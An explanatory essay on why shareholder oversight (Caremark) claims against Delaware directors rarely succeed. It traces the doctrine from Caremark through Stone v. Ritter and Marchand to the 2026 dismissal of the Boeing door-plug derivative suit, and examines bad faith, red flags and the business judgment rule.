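# Why corporate oversight claims rarely succeed against directors

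## What an oversight claim is and who can bring it

An oversight claim is a lawsuit in which shareholders accuse a company's directors or officers of failing, in bad faith, to monitor the company. American lawyers usually call it a Caremark claim, after the 1996 Delaware decision that set out its terms. Shareholders tend to bring one after a disaster has cost the company money, and judges usually dismiss it early.

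In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Federal regulators later alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. Shareholders sued the directors, but in August 2026 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn dismissed the suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, before discovery, when both sides must hand over evidence.

### Why Delaware law applies

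Boeing assembled that jet in Washington State, and it took off from Oregon. The suit went to a Delaware court because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state that chartered a company governs relations among the company, its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company does business. The Delaware Supreme Court defended the doctrine against a California statute that applied California corporate law to companies from other states if they did most of their business in California and Californians held most of their voting shares. In *Vantagepoint Venture v. Examen, Inc* (Holland, 2005), the court refused to apply the statute to a Delaware company, partly because a company could then fall under one state's rules one year and another's the next.

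Founders can choose the state where they incorporate, and most large companies have chosen Delaware. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of US stock market listings as Delaware companies. It credits the state's flexible statute and its Court of Chancery, a specialist business court whose judges have written most of modern American corporate case law. The report promotes Delaware, however, and other sources describe companies leaving. Tian (2026), in *Delaware's federal court forced litigation funders into the open*, reports that they are doing so at an accelerating rate, and Dell's shareholders have voted to leave, according to Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*. Delaware registered 334,461 new entities in 2025, over 15% more than the year before, but about 70% were limited liability companies,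 a form that big listed firms seldom use. The total therefore doesn't tell us much about whether the big firms are staying, though Delaware's rules still cover most of them for now.

### Directors, officers and their duties

A board of directors is a small group, elected by the shareholders, that meets a handful of times a year. Boeing's board had twelve members, met at least every two months, and oversaw a company with more than 150,000 employees. Under Delaware's corporation statute, the board manages the company or directs those who do. In practice, boards set long-term plans and hire and fire the executive officers, according to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware. Officers such as the chief executive and the finance chief run the business from day to day.

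The board has to authorize only the largest decisions, such as a merger or the choice of a chief executive. Employees many layers down make nearly all the others, and some of those can do the company enormous damage. Oversight claims concern how much, say, twelve part-time directors must know about what 150,000 employees are doing.

Directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and to read critically what management gives them. Only gross negligence breaches this duty, which in Delaware corporate law means conduct close to recklessness. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. The most obvious breach is a private deal at the company's expense. Will (2026), a judge of the Court of Chancery, describes loyalty as "a state of mind" in the speech *Back to Basics*.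 Directors are also disloyal if they knowingly neglect the job, even if they gain nothing from it, or if they have the company break the law because doing so is profitable.

Directors owe neither duty to employees, customers or the public. They may look after those groups as a means to long-term value for shareholders, but not as an end in itself. Will argues that a board able to defend any decision by pointing to some group that benefited would be accountable to nobody. On this view, environmental, labor and consumer law should protect outsiders, and directors must seek profit within the limits those laws set. The argument depends heavily on such laws existing, because corporate law does not provide the missing protection where legislators have not yet written them.

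### Whose claim it is

When directors breach a duty and the company loses money as a result, the claim belongs to the company because it is the injured party. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, but few boards will vote to sue themselves. The law therefore lets a shareholder bring the claim in the company's name, through a derivative suit. Aneiros and Woody, in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect*, consider this virtually the only way to hold managers to account for wrongs against their own company. They contrast it with a direct suit, in which shareholders complain of an injury to themselves, for example when a board has surplus profits but refuses to pay a dividend.

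Any money recovered in a derivative suit goes to the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The oversight suit that followed, which came before the door plug case, settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing received the money. The shareholders who had sued benefited only to the extent that the payment raised the value of their shares. Aneiros and Woody stress that the families of the dead were not plaintiffs.

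The crash victims' families could not have brought the oversight claim. Boeing's directors owed their duties to Boeing and its shareholders, and only a shareholder can sue in the company's name. Buying a share would not have helped a bereaved family much either, because any money recovered goes to the company. Outsiders can sue under the ordinary law of torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and contracts. Under Holland's opinion, both fall outside the internal affairs doctrine, so Delaware's rules about directors do not govern those claims. Prosecutors can also obtain money for victims. In 2025 Boeing agreed with the Justice Department to pay a further $444.5 million to the crash victims' families and beneficiaries.

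A derivative suit seeks to recover the company's loss, so deaths and injuries count only through what they cost the company in fines, settlements and lost business. A billing fraud that injures nobody can therefore support a much larger claim than an accident that hurts many people but costs the company little. Caremark, the case that gave oversight claims their name, was much closer to a billing fraud than to an accident.

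### The Caremark case

Caremark International was an Illinois health care company that provided treatments such as infusions and growth hormone therapy outside hospitals. Part of its revenue came from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, and federal law forbade it to pay anyone for referring patients covered by them. Caremark paid doctors under consulting contracts and research grants, and some of those doctors sent it patients. The contracts were not illegal in themselves, but any of them might have hidden a kickback.

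Federal investigators opened an inquiry into Caremark in 1991. On August 4, 1994, a grand jury in Minnesota indicted the company, alleging that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million for distributing a growth hormone drug that Caremark sold. The first shareholder complaint is dated the next day. Caremark eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million to government agencies, private insurers and others. The shareholders wanted the directors to repay that money.

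The two sides settled instead. Because a settlement ends the claim for every shareholder, including those who took no part, a judge has to approve it as fair. William Allen, the chancellor who headed the court, reviewed this one. The company received no money. The plaintiffs had asked the directors who were also officers to give up stock options, but they dropped that demand in negotiation. The final settlement consisted mostly of promises that Caremark would not pay for referrals, that the full board would discuss changes in health care regulation twice a year, and that a committee of four directors would oversee compliance. The law already prohibited the payments, and the board already had a working compliance committee. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, found the benefits "very modest" but approved the deal because he judged the claims the company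 was giving up "extremely weak". The plaintiffs' lawyers received $816,000 in fees plus expenses.

To assess how weak the claims were, Allen had to define the directors' duty. In the leading precedent, a 1963 price-fixing case called *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing. Read broadly, that allowed a board to do nothing until it had reason to suspect a problem. Allen thought the court would no longer accept that reading. In recent takeover cases it had treated the board's role as a serious one, and a board cannot supervise a company without timely information. Federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991 had also raised the penalties for corporate crime while rewarding companies that had compliance programs, and no sensible director could ignore these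 incentives. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate, covering legal compliance as well as business performance. *A New Caremark Era* (Shapira, 2021) describes this as a change from a reactive duty to a proactive one.

Allen nevertheless called the plaintiffs' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. The plaintiffs accused the directors of not paying attention, rather than of self-dealing or a corrupt motive, and Allen saw two forms that such inattention could take. In the first, a board makes a decision that loses money. A court may then examine the board's process but not the merits of its decision. Even a choice the judge thinks "stupid" or "egregious" creates no liability if the process was rational or the directors were trying in good faith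 to serve the company. Allen reasoned that shareholders can spread their money over many companies and so want each of them to take risks, whereas directors who must personally pay for losses will approve fewer risks.

Sometimes a board decides nothing because nobody has told it that anything is wrong. A plaintiff then has to blame the directors for not knowing, though directors of any sizable company don't know most of what goes on in it. Allen held that only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", such as making no attempt at all to set up a reporting system, would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He admitted that this test was "quite high" but thought it probably good for shareholders, since capable people might otherwise refuse to serve on boards.

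Caremark's directors easily met the standard. Lawyers had revised the company's guide to contracts with doctors roughly every year and had advised the board that the contracts were lawful. An outside auditor had reported no material weakness in the company's controls, and the board had approved an ethics manual and a confidential hotline for staff. These measures did not prevent the crime. According to the indictment, the payments to the Minneapolis doctor ran from 1986 through 1993, while the company was tightening its rules. Allen thought that no sensibly designed system catches everything. The law required an honest attempt, which the directors had made.

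These were one judge's remarks on a settlement that both sides wanted him to approve, so no one in court argued against it. They became firm law in 2006, when the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter*. That court also treated a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty, whereas Allen had written mostly about care, and it required that directors know they are not doing their job. People still disagree about whether the doctrine is too weak or too strong. Shapira collects complaints from scholars, one of whom called it a "toothless tiger". Will makes the opposite complaint, that oversight liability has grown into a way of blaming directors "whenever bad things happen to the company". The Boeing dismissal, eleven months after Will's speech, is hard to reconcile with Will's complaint.

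### Four obstacles and how they connect

When the Caremark case settled, the directors had already asked the court to dismiss it on two grounds. They argued that the plaintiffs had no good excuse for going around the board, and that the company's charter protected directors from paying damages. A plaintiff today meets both of these obstacles and two others:

1. Bad faith: the plaintiff must show that the directors intentionally neglected or consciously disregarded their responsibilities, and even gross negligence falls short of that.
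2. Deference: under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors decided loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis, and do not review whether they decided well.
3. Exculpation: section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows a charter clause that removes money damages for breaches of the duty of care.
4. Demand: a shareholder must first ask the board to bring the company's claim, unless at least half of the directors could not judge that request impartially.

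The third obstacle makes the first hard to avoid. Where a charter has an exculpation clause, directors can be made to pay only for bad faith, not for carelessness. This affects demand because plaintiffs in oversight cases usually try to show that directors cannot judge the lawsuit impartially by showing that they face a substantial likelihood of liability in it. The plaintiff must therefore plead specific facts showing bad faith by each of at least half the directors, just to settle who controls the suit. Deference makes those facts harder to find, since courts presume that directors who responded to a warning, even badly, did so in good faith. All of this happens before discovery, so, as Shapira summarizes it, plaintiffs had to prove what was in the directors' minds without the internal documents that might reveal it. Shareholders can now often inspect some company records before they sue.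 Boeing's shareholders did so and brought their claim against ten of the twelve directors, but still could not make out bad faith.

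## Bad faith and red flags: what directors must have known

Boeing's directors had heard for years about problems in the company's factories, but that did not make them liable. A shareholder also has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware's highest court settled on this requirement in two 2006 decisions, *Disney* and *Stone v. Ritter*, and judges have since been working out what evidence can meet it.

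### Negligence, gross negligence and bad faith

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. It is enough to make a driver pay for the injuries that follow, but a director of a Delaware company does not breach a duty unless the carelessness amounts to gross negligence. Even gross negligence is not enough for an oversight claim, which requires bad faith.

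Suppose a food company sends its directors a thick packet before each meeting, and one packet contains a laboratory report of bacteria in a plant. A director who skims the packet and misses the report has probably been negligent. If the board then votes to double the plant's output after ten minutes of discussion, without asking anyone about hygiene, a court might find gross negligence. A director who reads the report, understands that the law requires the company to act on it, and keeps quiet to protect a pending sale of the business has acted in bad faith, even if no more customers fall ill than in the other two cases.

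Gross negligence and bad faith are hard to distinguish by their definitions. Gross negligence is close to recklessness, which a Delaware statute cited by Zurn defines as being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarding it. Bad faith also involves conscious disregard, but of one's responsibilities rather than of a risk. Directors who know of a grave danger to the company usually also know that they are supposed to respond to it, so a court can't separate the two just by asking whether the directors knew of the danger. It has to ask how clearly the situation required them to act, and much of the law on red flags is an attempt to answer that question.

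The definition of bad faith comes from a dispute over severance pay. Disney hired the talent agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him about fourteen months later. He left with roughly $130 million under his contract. Shareholders sued the directors, but the Court of Chancery cleared them after a trial. It defined bad faith as intentional dereliction of duty or conscious disregard of one's responsibilities, and found neither. According to Quimbee's case summary *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation (Disney V)*, the shareholders appealed, arguing among other things that this definition was wrong.

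The Supreme Court kept the definition and ruled for the directors. It held that a director who wants to hurt the company is plainly in bad faith, and that one who is grossly negligent without any ill will is not. Between these two cases, the court observed in the text Open Casebook reproduces, directors with no conflicting interest sometimes do things "more culpable than simple inattention". They might act for some purpose other than the company's good, intend to break the law, or deliberately fail to act despite a known duty to act. Most oversight claims accuse directors of this deliberate failure to act.

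The shareholders also complained that the trial judge had changed the test for bad faith. Before the trial he described directors with a "we don't care about the risks" attitude, and afterwards he referred to intentional dereliction of duty. The extract in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong shows that the Supreme Court saw no real difference between the two. The earlier phrase makes it clearer that bad faith requires neither malice nor greed, since it also covers directors who know their duties and don't care enough to perform them.

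### *Stone v. Ritter* moves oversight into the duty of loyalty

*Disney* did not settle where this kind of bad faith belonged among directors' duties. The same court settled that five months later, in a case about the bank AmSouth. According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to file the suspicious-transaction reports that anti-money-laundering law requires. Two shareholders, William and Sandra Stone, sued fifteen present and former directors.

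In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Holland upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit. A Treasury agency had found the board's oversight of the bank's compliance program inadequate, but the bank did have a compliance system, and nothing suggested that warnings had reached the directors. *Stone v. Ritter 11.06.06* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2020) explains that the court relied largely on a report by the consultants KPMG, which described a designated compliance officer, a compliance department, staff training and regular reports to the board. The employees who should have used this system had failed to do so. Gibson Dunn (2006) told clients that, where there are no red flags, courts judge directors by what they did to make sure a reasonable reporting system existed, not by what employees later did wrong.

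The law firm Morris James points out that the plaintiffs in the original Caremark case had alleged a lack of care. Holland instead treated such a failure as disloyalty, reasoning that a director cannot be loyal to a company without believing in good faith that her actions serve it, and that a director who knows she is neglecting her responsibilities has no such belief. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* stresses that after *Stone* the duty of loyalty is not limited to conflicts of interest, financial or otherwise.

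This helped plaintiffs because exculpation clauses do not cover disloyalty, so directors who lose an oversight case may have to pay. But plaintiffs now have to prove knowledge, which is much harder than proving carelessness. Scholars had been arguing over whether good faith should be a third duty alongside care and loyalty. *Stone* made it part of loyalty, and *The Convergence of Good Faith and Oversight* interprets the result as a compromise that denied supporters a formally separate duty but gave them its substance.

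Holland also gave plaintiffs two ways to show bad faith. They can show that the directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls. Or they can show that the directors had a system and consciously failed to monitor what it turned up. Lawyers call these information-systems claims and red-flag claims. (They often group with them a claim that directors knowingly had the company break the law for profit.)

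The plaintiff has to prove the directors' state of mind, usually without written evidence of it. A Delaware judge wrote in a 2023 case against Walmart's directors, "Sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions." *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) quotes this line and describes how courts instead infer the directors' state of mind from their actions and the circumstances. If the board had no oversight system, judges look at how central the neglected risk was to the business. If it had one, they look at how clear the warnings were and how closely they related to the harm that followed.

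### Blue Bell: a board without a system

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made little besides ice cream. In early 2015 it had an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can kill people in poor health, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had on sale, stopped production at all of its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts. It then ran short of cash and had to accept a private investment that diluted the existing shareholders, one of whom, Jack Marchand, sued.

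In the years before the outbreak, inspectors had found hygiene problems at Blue Bell's plants, and managers were receiving a growing number of positive tests for listeria. Marchand obtained board documents and found no sign that the directors had discussed any of this. The lawyers Mentzel and Barney summarize his case as a complaint that the board stayed uninformed while management received more and more reports.

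The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, used outside auditors and underwent government inspections, and its managers reported to the board on operations. In that court's view, Marchand was really complaining that the controls had not worked, and under *Stone* a bad outcome does not prove bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Leo Strine looked for some effort by the board itself to keep track of food safety, and listed what was missing according to the complaint:

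- No committee of the board dealt with food safety.
- No procedure required managers to tell the board about food safety compliance, risks or reports.
- The board had no schedule for considering food safety, whether every quarter or twice a year.
- In the period before the deaths, managers received reports that amounted to red or at least yellow flags, and the board's minutes show no sign that they passed them on.
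- Managers gave the board some favorable news about food safety but left out important reports that gave a very different picture.
- The minutes suggest no regular discussion of food safety at all.

The manuals and inspections did not help the directors because they showed only that managers were taking the steps food law requires of any producer, not that the board was exercising oversight. It was also not enough that managers talked to the directors about operations in general. Managers do that at every company, so no board could fail the test if it counted as oversight.

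A plaintiff in this kind of case does not have to show that the directors knew about the danger. Blue Bell's directors apparently did not know about the listeria, and the complaint was about that ignorance. But they must have known that they were making no effort to find out. Strine was willing to infer this because of what the company sold. *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) highlights the court's description of food safety as the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" for such a business. Strine also used the term "mission critical", which lawyers have since applied to any compliance risk that a board is expected to monitor directly. It is much more likely that the directors of an ice cream company thought about whether the ice cream was safe to eat and left the matter alone than that they never thought about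 it. Shapira sees the main purpose of information-systems claims as combating this "willful blindness", since directors may prefer not to learn how a company makes its profits.

The ruling allowed the suit to continue but did not establish that Marchand's allegations were true. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) described the facts as unusual and oversight claims as still about as hard to win as Allen had judged them in 1996. The ruling also required little of boards, which have wide discretion over how to monitor a risk and need only make an honest attempt. Any board with a competent lawyer can set up a committee, schedule discussions of the main risk and keep minutes. A plaintiff suing a board that has done this will normally have to argue that the system produced warnings and the directors ignored them.

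### What turns a warning into a red flag

Directors of a large company read about problems at nearly every meeting. To count as a red flag, a warning has to pass four tests, which Zurn's opinion in the Boeing case assembles from earlier decisions:

1. It reached the directors. A flag helps a plaintiff only if someone waved it in the directors' faces or displayed it where a careful observer would see it. Knowledge that stayed with managers does not count, and the directors must have known what the warning was about.
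2. It signaled that the company was breaking the law or heading for some other corporate trauma. News of an ordinary business problem does not qualify, because courts leave business risks to the board's judgment.
3. It called for the board to act. The need must have been "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty".
4. It resembled what later went wrong. The failure to act must have caused the trauma, and directors who ignore a warning about one problem have not caused a different one.

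Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026), in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, extract a similar list from the opinion. Even a long series of reports can fail these tests. In a 2016 case, shareholders of the bank Capital One argued that the regular reports its directors had received between June 2011 and January 2015 amounted to a series of red flags. The court called them "yellow flags of caution" at most. In a 2021 case, Marriott's shareholders relied on updates telling the board that cybersecurity needed improvement at Starwood, a hotel group Marriott had bought. The court did not accept that these were red flags.

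Even a genuine red flag leads to liability only if the directors consciously ignored it. In a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2023 that plaintiffs must do more than show that directors responded to a red flag in a "weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent manner". McDonald's directors had known about the harassment, but they had also taken steps against it, and the court dismissed the claim. A few weeks earlier, the court had refused to dismiss a claim against David Fairhurst, who ran the company's human resources department. That decision held that officers also owe a duty of oversight and may not consciously ignore warnings that the company will suffer harm, and that the same bad faith standard applies to them.

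Together, these rules strongly favor directors who take some action. Almost any response to a warning is evidence that they did not ignore it, and courts presume that they chose the response in good faith. Zurn cites a series of decisions under which a failed remedy generally does not imply bad faith, and a court will not reconsider whether the remedy came soon enough or went far enough.

### *In re Boeing*

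Few boards have had stronger reasons to be active than Boeing's. In January 2021, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the company accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department suspends a criminal charge while a company keeps certain promises. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and over $2 billion in compensation. In May it settled three Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cases about its oversight of suppliers for a penalty of about $27 million. The settlement of the first shareholder suit then created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, required at least three directors to have a background in aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the job of chief executive from that of chair.

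The new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on safety incidents, debris left in aircraft, faulty paperwork and the program for employees to raise concerns. The audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks. All twelve directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX, and seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, had delivered the plane's fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with defective rivets. To reach the rivets, Boeing's workers had to remove four bolts and open the door plug. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. They made no record of the removal and did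 not have anyone inspect the work.

The shareholders who sued claimed that Boeing's directors had ignored red flags, not that the company lacked a reporting system. The second claim would have been hard to make, because the shareholders had used their right to inspect company records and had obtained many of the board's papers. They spent 95 pages of their complaint reciting reports and presentations that the directors had received over three years, and told the court that even this list was incomplete. They argued that nearly every update about manufacturing risk was a red flag. Zurn rejected all of these alleged red flags, for several reasons.

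Some of the reports concerned business risks. Managers told the board that the workforce after the pandemic was new and inexperienced, and that Boeing faced the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". They also reported that defective parts needed repair and that delays forced workers to do some jobs out of sequence. The shareholders argued that inexperienced people working out of sequence make mistakes, which is roughly what happened at Renton. But it is legal to employ inexperienced people, and a complicated factory will always have some repairs and delays. Zurn thought updates about such general risks might be a sign that the reporting system was working.

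The reports about removal records were the most closely related to the accident. FAA rules require a manufacturer to document parts that workers remove and replace, and the workers at Renton had not done so. In 2022 and 2023, directors learned from the yearly compliance reports that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the reports did not specify what these concerned. To show what they concerned, the shareholders cited a plea agreement that Boeing negotiated after the accident, which mentions numerous FAA actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals. Zurn called this an inference drawn in hindsight. Nothing in the complaint showed that the directors had known the subject of the notices, so it did not establish that they had seen this red flag.

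The directors did know that some workers were incorrectly stamping manufacturing steps. A stamp certifies that a step is complete. Managers had listed the problem as a compliance risk and described two plans for correcting it. They reported new training, simpler instructions and an extensive search for root causes. In 2023 they also reported that the rate of incorrect stamping had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Even so, Zurn found that management was "iteratively addressing" the risk and had not signaled that the board itself had to step in.

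The remaining reports had too little to do with the accident. The directors had heard that debris in newly built aircraft exceeded Boeing's own limit, that unapproved parts had been installed, that factories were losing track of tools, and that some employees who inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf alleged retaliation. All of these problems can make an aircraft less safe, but the shareholders did not claim that any of them had contributed to the missing bolts.

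The complaint also attacked the board's production targets, which the shareholders said Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn treated a production target as a business decision and noted that, by the shareholders' own account, Boeing postponed its targets when problems arose. In April 2022, managers planned to raise 737 MAX production to 38 a month by the end of the year, but by December they had moved that goal to the middle of 2023. A federal court in Virginia had allowed other claims over the accident to proceed, but that ruling did not help the shareholders. Those claims concerned what Boeing had told investors about its safety oversight, and a misleading statement about oversight does not prove that directors neglected oversight.

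Zurn summed up the problem with the 95 pages by quoting the defendants' brief: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." A court can infer bad faith from inaction only if the warning was so unmistakable that an honest director would have acted. If a board receives hundreds of reports and every one counts as a warning, the failure to act on any particular one reveals very little about what the directors were thinking. Zurn did not deny that the reports described real problems, but they were yellow flags at best, and many included an account of what managers were doing in response.

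### Whether the test rewards paperwork

After *Boeing*, directors who receive full reports and respond without success are safe in nearly all circumstances. Defense lawyers therefore stress documentation. Wachtell Lipton (2026) calls a good-faith effort, "appropriately documented", a bulwark against liability, and Yim and colleagues advise boards to record their oversight in the minutes. However, a judge can count 23 meetings in the board papers but is much less likely to learn from them whether anyone asked a hard question. A company might therefore protect its directors with committees and slide decks without changing anything in the factory. Shapira calls this "cosmetic compliance" and sees preventing it, along with repeat offending, as the main purpose of red-flag claims. Boeing had two safety failures in about five years, and the Justice Department concluded that it had broken the promises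 it made after the first.

Accepting the shareholders' theory would arguably be worse. Zurn warned that it would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Shareholders find their red flags by inspecting the board's papers, so if each frank report increased the directors' risk of liability, the directors' lawyers would soon recommend fewer and blander reports. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, accordingly present detailed records as a defense. They represented Boeing and the individual defendants, so one would expect them to welcome the ruling, but the argument about incentives is sound without their support. *Marchand* already prevents a board from abolishing its reports, but it does much less to stop a board from making them less detailed.

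The ruling on removal records is harder to defend on this ground. The directors escaped that allegation because the reports mentioned FAA notices without saying what they were about. More informative reports would have exposed them to a greater risk of liability. That gives directors a reason to prefer vague reports, an incentive the court tries to avoid creating in the rest of the opinion. A board that deliberately kept its reports vague would be acting in bad faith, but a shareholder would need evidence that the vagueness was deliberate. Directors who just don't ask what a regulator's letters are about have at worst been grossly negligent.

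On stamping, the shareholders could point to one specific breach of manufacturing rules that the board knew about and that was no better after three years, so the objection that they were calling everything a red flag has less force. The directors were protected because management kept trying to fix the problem. Yim and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank, where the court let a claim proceed against directors who had taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice. Those directors had allegedly delayed so that the bank could find a way to replace the revenue. The comparison suggests that the reason for a delay matters more than its length. This fits a test of loyalty, but it offers little to anyone concerned mainly with how long the violation lasts.

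The similarity test also depends on how one describes an accident. If the problem was four missing bolts, reports about debris and lost tools are irrelevant. But federal investigators described the blowout as a symptom of "systemic nonconformance issues", and by that description nearly every report about sloppy work was a warning. Zurn took the narrower view. The broader view would make almost any quality report relevant to almost any accident, so some limit is necessary, but a narrow one puts plaintiffs at a disadvantage when the underlying cause is a general lack of discipline.

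Some scholars doubt that courts really judge directors' states of mind. *Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025), by a law professor at the London School of Economics, argues that Delaware's judges supplement the official test with a hidden objective standard. In this view, judges partly assess how well the board performed, adjust their expectations to public pressure on corporations, and describe the result as bad faith. *Marchand* gives the argument some support. Strine had no direct evidence of what Blue Bell's directors were thinking, and his list of missing committees and schedules closely resembles a list of what a competent board would have had. But a judge could also use that list purely as evidence of the directors' state of mind, because the more obvious a precaution is, the less likely it is that someone omitted it by accident. *Boeing* is easier to explain under the official test,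 because if Zurn had been judging the board's performance, three years without improvement in stamping should have counted for more.

Part of the trouble is that the meaning of bad faith "remains elusive in theory, doctrine, and practice", as the law professor David Yosifon writes in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Yosifon on Escaping Bad Faith* (2026). In Legal Theory Blog's *Rhee on a Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (2026), Robert Rhee of the University of Florida proposes organizing the concept into four forms: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, failure of oversight, and waste, which means giving away the company's assets for nothing of value. Rhee treats intentional misconduct as the basic principle and the other three as versions of it adapted to recurring situations.

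Rhee also argues that courts and legislators have described the required state of mind badly, as intent, purpose or "bad faith", when they should ask whether the director knew the facts that made the conduct wrongful. Under that test, plaintiffs would not have to show that directors wanted to neglect their duties. It would probably not have saved the removal-records allegation against Boeing, because the shareholders could not show knowledge. The outcome for the stamping allegation is less clear. The directors knew that workers were still certifying steps incorrectly, but they also knew that managers were working on it, and someone would still have to decide whether leaving the matter to those managers was wrongful.

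Rhee separates private bad faith, which harms the company's interest in making a profit, from public bad faith, which harms its interest in obeying society's rules. The distinction matters when breaking a rule is profitable, because a director who allows the violation has acted in bad faith even though it may cost the shareholders nothing until a regulator discovers it.

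## Deference to business decisions and its limit at lawbreaking

Delaware's courts let directors make bad business decisions, but not illegal ones. In 2023 shareholders of the payments company Block challenged its purchase of the music service Tidal. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery decided that Block was "free to make a terrible business decision", Latham & Watkins reports. Block's directors would not have been free to stream music without paying for the rights, even if that had been profitable.

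### How the business judgment rule works

Under the business judgment rule, a judge starts by assuming that directors had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves beforehand and honestly believed it would help the company. A shareholder who wants the judge to examine the decision itself must allege facts that undermine at least one of these assumptions. Otherwise the judge asks only whether the decision had a rational business purpose, and almost every decision has one. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, Barnard, Lindemuth and colleagues (2026) describe a board that suspended and then dismissed its chief executive during a family dispute among the shareholders. The court applied this test and upheld the dismissal.

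If the shareholder does undermine the presumption, what happens next depends on how:

| What the shareholder shows | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Nothing that undermines the presumption | Leaves the decision alone, even if it was a poor one |
| Enough of the directors had a personal interest in the deal, or depended on someone who did | Makes the defendants prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company, in both process and price |
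| The directors decided with gross negligence | Finds a breach of the duty of care, though an exculpation clause usually rules out damages |
| The directors acted in bad faith | Finds a breach of the duty of loyalty, for which they may have to pay |

A personal interest means a financial benefit that the other shareholders do not share equally and that is large enough to matter to the director, according to the test Morris James (2026) summarizes. A director's ordinary fee does not count, because otherwise every paid director would have a conflict. One common way to rebut the presumption is to show that a controlling shareholder stood to gain from the transaction. NACD's *Latest Delaware Decisions Reveal Limits Business Judgement Rules* gives an example in which the court let a claim proceed against the founders of QPhoton over the company's sale. Oversight claims seldom involve such conflicts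 because directors rarely profit from neglecting their work, so plaintiffs in those cases have to show bad faith.

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it does not protect a board's failure to consider a subject. Blue Bell's directors, for example, had never discussed food safety, according to the shareholders. But once a board takes up a subject, the rule covers its decisions about how to monitor a danger, how to respond to bad news and how much risk the company should run.

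### Why courts defer

One reason is hindsight. People who know an accident happened find the earlier warnings more obvious than they were at the time, and judges see a decision only after it has gone wrong. William Chandler, then the chancellor, wrote in a 2009 case about Citigroup that it is "almost impossible" for a court looking back to determine whether directors evaluated a risk properly.

Judges also lack experience of running companies, which is a reason to defer to directors. This argument is weaker in Delaware, where the judges of the Court of Chancery specialize in business disputes and decide whether a merger price is fair when directors have a conflict. Courts also judge the work of surgeons and engineers with the help of expert witnesses, but surgeons have broadly agreed standards for an operation, while two competent boards can look at the same figures and disagree about whether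 to build a factory.

An example illustrates Allen's argument about shareholders' appetite for risk. Suppose a company can invest in a venture with a 60% chance of gaining $100 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million, for an average gain of $40 million. Someone who owns shares in a hundred companies wants all of them to accept ventures like this, because the gains will probably outweigh the losses across the portfolio. A director who might have to repay the $50 million personally, and who would receive almost none of the $100 million, will vote against it. Allen also argued that capable people might refuse to become directors for the same reason.

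This argument assumes the company bears the whole loss. Suppose failure would also cause the company's neighbors $200 million in damage. Counting everyone, the venture now loses $40 million on average. If the law makes the company pay for the damage, its shareholders will oppose the venture, and deference to the board does little harm. If the law doesn't, or if the company would go bankrupt before paying, shareholders may still expect to profit. Their willingness to take the risk is then a poor reason to leave the decision to directors who answer only to them.

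The arguments from hindsight and expertise hold up better against this objection. A judge doesn't become better at second-guessing a chemical plant's maintenance budget when an explosion harms the neighbors. The argument about finding willing directors also still applies, since personal liability frightens directors no matter who the victims are.

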